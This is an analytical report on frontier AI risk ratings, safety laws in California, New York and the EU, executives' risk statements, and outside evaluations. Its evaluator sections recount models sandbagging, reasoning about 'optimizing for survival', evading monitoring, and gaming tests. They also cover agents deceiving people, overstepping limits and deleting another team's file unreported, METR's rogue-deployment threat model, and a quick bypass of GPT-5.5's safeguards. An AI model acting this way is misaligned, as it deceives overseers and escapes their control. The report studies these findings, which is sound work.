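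Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That complaint is reasonable, because a law that makes a company's promise binding is much weaker if the company can wait until the promise becomes inconvenient to explain what it meant. OpenAI said it would make the meaning clearer in a later version of the framework, but in August its next update was still only planned.

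The evidence on autonomy is also thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes, but it also wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and saw it continue to make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. None of this proves that the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards, because OpenAI had not specified a threshold.

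OpenAI treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule that level out. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker, and accepted the more convenient answer. It also wrote that its monitoring of in-house use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against such risks. So if the safeguards were mandatory, OpenAI probably didn't have them.

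The evidence that the model was actually dangerous in this way is weaker. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was very capable of sabotage when told to attempt it but rarely acted deceptively. In a few cases, it did badly on purpose and reasoned about "optimizing for survival". OpenAI's own monitoring suggested that it had little tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI's liability depends a good deal on which rule in SB 53 the attorney general might use. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI could therefore have been sincere about what its framework meant and still have broken the law, if a court preferred the plainer reading.

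The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. As of early December 2026, no outcome was publicly known. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires only that a company choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly, and follow it or change it.

### New York and the European Union

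New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a final one in March 2026. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the final version as closer to California's law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Large developers must publish documents similar to those California requires: a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a transparency report.

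New York differs mainly in how closely the state will monitor companies. They must register with DIGIT, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, they must also assess catastrophic risk from in-house use and send summaries to the state, every quarter under current guidance. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) notes that anyone may report a suspected incident to DIGIT. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

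The state will also have some expertise of its own. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This review could matter more than the larger fines, because companies can easily satisfy a framework that nobody competent reads. Illinois's law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, instead adds independent audits of whether companies comply.

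In the EU, the regulator receives a fuller document than the public does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer might write to follow the EU's Code of Practice. In the draft, the company prepares a detailed model report before putting a model on the market and gives the report to the EU AI Office. It updates the report when the risks change materially, and normally reassesses its most capable models at least every six months. It publishes summaries of the framework and the model report only "as necessary".

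The Code covers more kinds of risk than the American laws. For example, a company must consider harmful manipulation of large populations, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. The rule on updates requires more than a change log, because the company must re-examine the model as well as the text. But the full report goes to the AI Office, so Europeans may not see much of the extra detail.

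| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Safety framework; transparency report by release day | Safety framework; transparency report by release day | Summaries of the framework and model report, as necessary |
| **Authority only** | Summaries of in-house risk assessments; incident reports | Summaries of in-house risk assessments; incident reports | Full model report and its updates |
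| **Executives' remarks** | Probably covered when they speak for the company about catastrophic risk | Ban on false statements, with its reach untested | No specific duty in METR's outline |

Congress could still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on 29 November that attempts to override them had been made through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants to let states keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones.

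### Whether the law covers what executives say

SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban extends beyond formal documents, so a blog post could violate it, and in principle an interview answer could too.

The ban would be hard to apply to an executive's remark, however. It covers the developer, so a court would first have to decide whether the executive was speaking for the company or giving a personal view. The remark would have to concern catastrophic risk in the law's narrow sense, which excludes most talk about jobs, misinformation or ordinary cybercrime. It would also have to be false or misleading in a way that matters. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 10% is making a forecast that nobody can check,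 and the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would protect most honest mistakes.

Simplified statements are a harder case. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precaution. Altman's version made the model sound more dangerous than the evidence showed, and a prosecutor seems very unlikely to object to that. Simplifying "we could not show that it is dangerous" to "it is safe" would understate the risk instead, which would be much riskier for the company.

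New York's attorney general will also be able to sue large developers for false statements, according to *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, a release from the governor's office carried by EIN Presswire. The National Law Review reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Nobody has yet tested how the rule on false statements applies to interviews or social media posts. METR's outline of an EU framework includes record-keeping and public documentation but no rule for spoken remarks.

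Older consumer-protection laws may reach executives more directly. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally for deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and other claims (PPC Land, 2026). The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, and the Florida Attorney General's complaint draws on the defendants' public statements. The case concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public, and a risk rating is more technical, but laws of this kind don't depend on a definition of catastrophic risk.

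## What executives say about a model's risk

Most claims about risk in executives' statements and company posts belong to one of five types, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Type of statement | Example | Speaker and setting | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast of a rating** | OpenAI will reach High for cybersecurity "soon" | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on X, 23 January 2026 | No such rating follows |
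| **Final rating** | GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" | Altman, on X, 5 February 2026 | The system card has a different verdict |
| **Assurance about safeguards** | Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" in releasing Mythos | Dianne Penn of Anthropic, to Axios, August 2026 | The safeguards turn out weaker than earlier ones |
| **Comparative claim** | Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | OpenAI, at the launch, 3 September 2026 | A rival does better on the same tests |
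| **Personal estimate of danger** | The chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade is above 10% | Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, in public remarks, September 2026 | Almost nothing, for years |

Mint reported that the "more conservative" remark by Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, concerned a more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos released in June. The comparison could have been with earlier Claude models, rival companies or Anthropic's own first plans. The remark is probably fair if it refers to precautions against hacking. But Simula found that the June release had become worse at blocking prompt injection, so it would be wrong to read "conservative" as covering every safeguard.

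OpenAI's claim that Astra is "the world's most aligned" model, which appears in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (2026), goes further than the test results described earlier. Those results compare Astra with Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and support the claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The broader claim would require the same tests on Claude and Gemini.

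OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra had become harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters at the launch briefing that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring. Reporters could therefore have heard both a superlative from the company and a serious reservation from one of its top executives.

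### Greg Brockman and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the same briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival.

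Brockman was less definite when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. The term AGI had once mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but he said it no longer triggered anything and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Altman had apparently come close to the same view days earlier. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as calling it, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term".

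Brockman's remark isn't a risk rating, because the Preparedness Framework has no level for AGI. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's published finding that Astra does not reach High for self-improvement, a level that requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Anyone who took Brockman literally would expect Astra to be at least High. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, though, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at that job.

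Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI doesn't claim in its launch materials that Astra is AGI. The most striking score in those materials is 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the model has to work out without instructions. Astra got that score with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning between moves, it scored 62.7%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said the result was not proof of AGI.

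### Altman's January post and the February system card

OpenAI had been preparing for a High cybersecurity rating for some time before Altman announced one. On 10 December 2025, the company wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was already planning "as though each new model could reach" that level. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string, had risen from 27% to 76% between August and November.

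On 23 January 2026, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "exciting launches" planned for its coding product, Codex, over the next month, and that the company would soon reach "the Cybersecurity High level on our preparedness framework". OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex 13 days later.

| | Altman's post, 23 January | System card, 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** | OpenAI is "going to reach" High | OpenAI treats the model as High because it cannot rule that level out |
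| **Model** | Coming Codex releases, with no model named | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| **Meaning of High** | No definition in the text | The framework's definition |
| **Evidence** | None | Three hacking tests and their limitations, plus results from outside testers |
| **Safeguards** | Restrictions to block cybercrime at first, then help with patching bugs | Safety training, monitoring, penalties for accounts, identity checks for some users |

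The post was useful mainly because it gave the people who defend computer systems two weeks' notice of a model that might make hacking easier. The day after the post, CISO Marketplace (2026), a site for security professionals, published advice on patching faster and planning for attackers who use AI.

The post did not define High, so readers' understanding of it depended on where they looked for a definition. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduced the framework's wording, which is about *automating* attacks. CISO Marketplace used a looser definition from OpenAI's December post, which also covered models that could "meaningfully assist" with a complex intrusion. "Cybersecurity High" sounds like good news to someone who has never seen the scale, and other outlets reversed its meaning. VOI's *OpenAI Prepares a Series of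 Codex Updates and Cyber Security Reinforcement* (2026) described High as an improvement in security that OpenAI was aiming for, and GMT8 Press' *Our network security framework is about to reach an advanced level* said Altman was announcing better defences.

The post also left out the main condition. "We are going to reach High" is a prediction about what a model will be able to do. The card supports only a prediction about what OpenAI will decide, "We will treat our next model as High", which was fairly safe to make after the December post.

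The evidence in the card explains why OpenAI was cautious. In one of its three tests, which involves attacking simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the networks had no defenders to detect and stop an intruder. A High rating concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, which these networks were not. OpenAI therefore wrote that good results on its tests were not sufficient for a High rating.

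The outside results were mixed too. The security company Irregular tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the exercises. It succeeded in 86% of its attempts at Irregular's simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse than the older model at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so small differences between their results don't mean much.

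Readers had none of this information in January, and Altman may not have had all of it. On 5 February, he had the system card but still wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high'" (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). Replacing "that hits" with "we're treating as" would have made the post accurate.

Other executives have conveyed the uncertainty in a short remark. When Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, talked to TIME about someone trying to make a virus like the one that causes COVID. He said Anthropic's modelling suggested that this "might be possible", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The remark is alarming, but it fits a precautionary decision better than Altman's "hits" does.

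### A dangerous decade and a "low" rating today

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, echoing a warning from a former colleague, Jacob Coxon (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter. At the time, Anthropic rated its models' alignment risk as "low".

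A person can hold both views because they concern different things. The rating covers only the risk of Anthropic's current models acting against people's intentions. Hubinger's estimate covers every developer's models over ten years, and most of those models don't exist yet.

An executive could call today's models low-risk and still be very worried about future ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this year's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, and that the chance doubles every year. Over ten years the risk adds up to about 10%, with half of it in the final year.

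In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risks of AI depend on how people build it and that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down, and he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* notes that he did not attribute the delay to any particular incident. The delay was a precaution for a model that Anthropic had not yet trained, so it provides little evidence about the risk of models the company had already rated.

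Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is harder to reconcile with a "low" rating that lasts. He wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. These agents would be more capable than those that broke into Hugging Face but about as misaligned. Anthropic should have published at least one more risk report by the time the twelve months end. If he is right about capabilities, a "low" rating in late 2027 would have to depend almost entirely on the models' good behaviour and on Anthropic's safeguards.

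Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's worry has a date, but he says only what a swarm "could be capable of". If no swarm has taken over the internet by September 2027, that may be because none was able to or because none tried.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger of their products to make them seem powerful, and of using that danger to argue for rules that favor the largest companies. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic warned in June 2026 about AI that improves itself, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

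Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the charge in the most detail, comparing the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its launches and fundraising. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote the June warning three days after the company confidentially filed to go public. Amodei's September essay came ten days before a new Claude model, and his November essay came eleven days after the shares began trading. The writer admits that nobody can prove the timing was deliberate.

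The dates are weak evidence because Anthropic launches models so often. Judging by its launch and system card dates, it released new models on 9 June, 30 June, 24 July, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. About 70% of the days in that period fall within ten days of a release, so a warning published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too.

The share price isn't conclusive evidence either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, which suggests that investors didn't mind it. But the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the essay.

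A warning can be both convenient and true. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. This supports Anthropic's claim in June that AI was starting to speed up its own development, though it doesn't mean a catastrophe is coming. Karpf's criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) applies even if Amodei is sincere. Karpf argues that Anthropic's chief executive shouldn't be the one to decide how fast the industry goes, because the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

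Other critics think executives understate the danger. Both camps can cite Anthropic's share prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasised that 93 of the document's 335 pages were about risk, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX used 38 pages for its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company, because the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment as an ordinary business problem.

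The prospectus's treatment of the training delay is more informative than the page count, since companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic had already disclosed in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. It presented the delay to investors as a possible competitive disadvantage and to the public, more flatteringly, as a higher standard of safety. Both descriptions can be accurate.

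The November essay can also be criticized for playing down risk. Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely and promises that it would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. The objection seems right to the extent that Anthropic can keep its promise only if it notices the problem, and its pre-release tests did not reveal Mythos 5's recklessness.

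David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to a Digital Market Reports article that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. It had paused part of its training in August and delayed Astra, which gives the reply some support. Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss as marketing, because it did OpenAI no good. But a company with a broken culture can still publish a correct rating, so his resignation alone doesn't show which of the reports, if any, were too reassuring.

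### What evidence would help

The best test of executives' public statements about risk would be to compare them with their companies' internal assessments. The internal assessments should be less alarming than the public statements if the warnings are mainly marketing, and more alarming if executives are playing down the risk.

The limited evidence from reviewers with access to internal material suggests that Anthropic, at least, plays down risk. METR and Mythos 5 both had such access when they reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, and each review was less reassuring than the report on at least one point. Neither review is conclusive, because METR still judged the catastrophic risk to be low and Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model.

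Commercially risky decisions that a company doesn't advertise are also informative. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei delayed the release by nearly a week for tests, although competitors were about to launch models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, described the episode months later. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to wait, though the story did make Anthropic look good when it came out.

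The errors described so far also suggest that the two charges may apply to different kinds of statement. Altman overstated what the evidence showed about GPT-5.3-Codex's capability. Anthropic understated the seriousness of its models' behaviour when it first described the July break-ins as closer to operational failures. A company has a commercial reason to make both mistakes, because customers want a model that is both powerful and under control. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and Kaplan's careful remark about capability doesn't fit it.

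Outsiders still can't check the most prominent recent example, Anthropic's claimed delay to pretraining. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic has since begun working with some, but thezvi reports that the access has fallen short of the promise. An evaluator who had seen the training schedule before the essay came out could confirm whether the delay was real.

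## What outside evaluators test and what they may publish

Most outside evaluators measure what a model can do in one field, such as biology or hacking, and leave the risk rating to the developer. Few could check a claim about a company's training schedule. How much they can learn and publish depends on their arrangement with the company.

### Four arrangements

Some evaluators test a model before release, and the developer reports their results in its system card. SecureBio and Irregular tested Astra this way, and Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI describes SecureBio's and Irregular's work on Astra without saying how long it took, whether OpenAI paid for it or who could veto publication. Irregular is a commercial company, so OpenAI probably paid for its work.

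These evaluators sometimes publish their own accounts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes an overall judgement that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which OpenAI's summary leaves out. Other results don't fit a developer's scale. The trade news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it was completely wrong about what the test was measuring. This helps in interpreting Sol's other scores, but OpenAI's framework has no level for it.

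Government institutes such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) don't need developers' money, but they need developers' consent to test an unreleased model and enough time with it. UK AISI had too little time with Astra to finish testing how well people could monitor it.

UK AISI also publishes results itself, including some that a developer might not want published. On 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release, AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download them. In July, UK AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In a joint test that month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer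 Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models.

METR sometimes assesses whole companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to unpublished information. METR relies on donors, whom it thanks in its *Progress Report* (2026).

Evaluators who run a public tracker need no agreement with the developers whose models they test. They can test at any time and publish what they find, but they can generally test only released models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched such a tracker in December 2026.

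| | Tests in the developer's card | Government institutes | Company assessments | Public trackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research | UK AISI, CAISI | METR | Gray Swan |
| **Access** | Unreleased models, sometimes with safeguards off | The same, plus open-weight models | Strongest internal models and non-public information | Released models |
| **Time** | Before release; OpenAI gives no length for Astra | Before or after release, sometimes too short | A set period, with plans to repeat | After release, at any time |
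| **Money** | OpenAI gives no terms for Astra | Government | Donors | A company that also works with developers |
| **Control over publication** | The developer writes the card; some evaluators also publish | The institute writes its own reports | METR writes the report; companies approve the use of their non-public information | The evaluator |
| **Verdict** | Mostly scores | Scores and findings about conduct | A conclusion about several companies together | A ranking |

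None of the four arrangements normally produces a rating on a developer's own scale. This is partly reasonable, because a rating commits the company to certain safeguards and the definitions leave room for judgement. But an evaluator could say whether it thinks a model meets a published definition. METR did something close to this when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. Readers could then compare METR's view with Anthropic's.

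### UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It used 95 capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty, as well as *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

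According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on expert-level challenges and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Both were far ahead of GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%). On the range, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

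These results can't show which model is better. Even if both models had the same one-in-four chance of completing the range on each run, their totals over ten runs would differ about four times out of five. Mythos Preview's score on expert challenges also varied. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* had put it at 73% in April, which would place the model slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 instead of slightly behind.

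UK AISI later tested the models again, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the updated results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert challenges** | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| **The Last Ones, first comparison** | 2 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| **The Last Ones, later tests** | 3 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 runs, with a newer version |
| **Cooling Tower, an industrial control range** | Not solved | Not solved at first; 3 of 10 runs with the newer version |

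The later gap on The Last Ones could still be luck, because two equally good models would differ by three or more runs about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, is better evidence of an improvement. Anthropic used the same name for both versions, so readers need the date of a "Mythos Preview" result to tell which version was tested.

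The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models paid no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, which are the concern of OpenAI's Critical level. But the models were still improving when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), so an attacker with a bigger budget might do better.

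UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and, in six hours, developed a way around them that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been unnecessarily cautious in restricting Mythos Preview to a small group, since GPT-5.5 was about as capable and already publicly available. The scores are equally consistent with OpenAI not having been cautious enough. Deciding between these conclusions depends on residual risk, but the scores measure only capability. The quick defeat of GPT-5.5's safeguards slightly favours the conclusion that OpenAI was not cautious enough.

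The spring scores are now out of date. Both models had already solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set UK AISI uses to track progress. In December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model had succeeded in every test on UK AISI's most difficult range, a hardened corporate network.

### SecureBio's tests of Astra

SecureBio tested several versions of Astra before its release, including a helpful-only one, with OpenAI's safeguard classifiers off. It looked at the model's biological knowledge, its ability to carry out long tasks, and its refusals. Experts also reviewed some of the answers by hand.

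| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Virology Capabilities Test** | 57.8% | No figure in Astra's card |
| **Virology Capabilities Test, version 2** | 57.7% | No figure in Astra's card |
| **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test** | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| **WCB** | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| **ReproBAIT**, rebuilding published biological AI models | 83% of the published performance | 69% |
| **Advanced Screening Evasion** | 0.728 | 0.726 |

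Both virology scores were the highest SecureBio had seen. Astra did no better than Sol on the other knowledge tests and did worse on one. It improved more at working by itself. On ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. Astra came much closer than Sol to the original tool's performance, although the comparison covers only six tasks. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design workable proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

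The screening result could be misleading in either direction. The two models' scores differed by a negligible 0.002, but one of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen to earn full credit on both grading criteria. SecureBio's experts had concerns about the efficiency and reliability of the approach in that answer, so it is unclear whether the approach would work in practice.

SecureBio's virology score is a useful check on OpenAI's. OpenAI's results on the same test come to about 60% when scored by SecureBio's method, two points from SecureBio's score. That gap is small for a test of 322 questions, especially since the versions of the model may have differed. Readers of a system card can rarely confirm this kind of agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator.

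What SecureBio's tests contributed to the rating is less clear. OpenAI counts outside testing among its evidence for the High rating, but cites only its own four design tests to explain why it didn't rate Astra Critical. That explanation doesn't discuss SecureBio's protein result, which also concerns design and was a first. The result may not have changed the decision, since designing a workable protein is far easier than designing a dangerous pathogen.

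### METR's report on four companies

METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. The results, published in May 2026, cover 16 February to 16 March. A report on a single model would have missed much of this risk, because companies use AI heavily in their own work, including models they have not released.

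METR organised its evidence around means, motive and opportunity. To assess what agents could do, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used AI. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting an opponent's actions.

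On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, it found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

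Anthropic's "very low" rating from February is compatible with METR's conclusion, because a small deployment that the company could shut down would not be a global catastrophe. Still, the conclusion would probably surprise a reader who had seen only the rating.

The companies could not veto the report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public information it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

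Any participating company could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. The four companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to disclose a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to those conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

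METR also made concessions to maintain good relations with the companies. It challenged redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is good evidence about the four as a group but doesn't help readers judge which has the biggest problem. METR openly acknowledges all this and stands by its conclusions.

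### Gray Swan's tracker and other tests of cheating

Gray Swan does encourage comparisons with its Frontier Hazard Tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 17 safety benchmarks, including one for *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan tests each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

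OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is too big to be chance, but the gap between the two lowest is less certain because 0.8% could represent only one or two runs.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes the case in its title for paying attention to such small offences. Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support, since it had seen milder recklessness in its models before Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database. But a cheating rate measures propensity, so it can't confirm or contradict a capability rating such as Critical.

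Other evaluators have also tested for cheating and got different results. UK AISI ran each model 475 times on its hacking tests and counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went beyond the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. According to Forkast, however, METR found that Sol cheated more than any public model it had evaluated before. Both findings could be right, because METR used its own tasks and software. To judge a claim that one model is more honest than another, readers therefore need to know which test it comes from.

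Gray Swan, which produces the ranking, also worked with OpenAI, the company in first place, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI published the results in Astra's system card. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, but it does make Gray Swan less independent than the tracker might suggest.

### What limits evaluators' independence

A study of twelve developers' safety frameworks found that none includes a commitment not to suppress outside evaluators' reports. Without this commitment, someone reading a system card that describes two outside tests can't tell whether there was a third whose results the developer didn't like. The finding doesn't show that any developer has suppressed a report.

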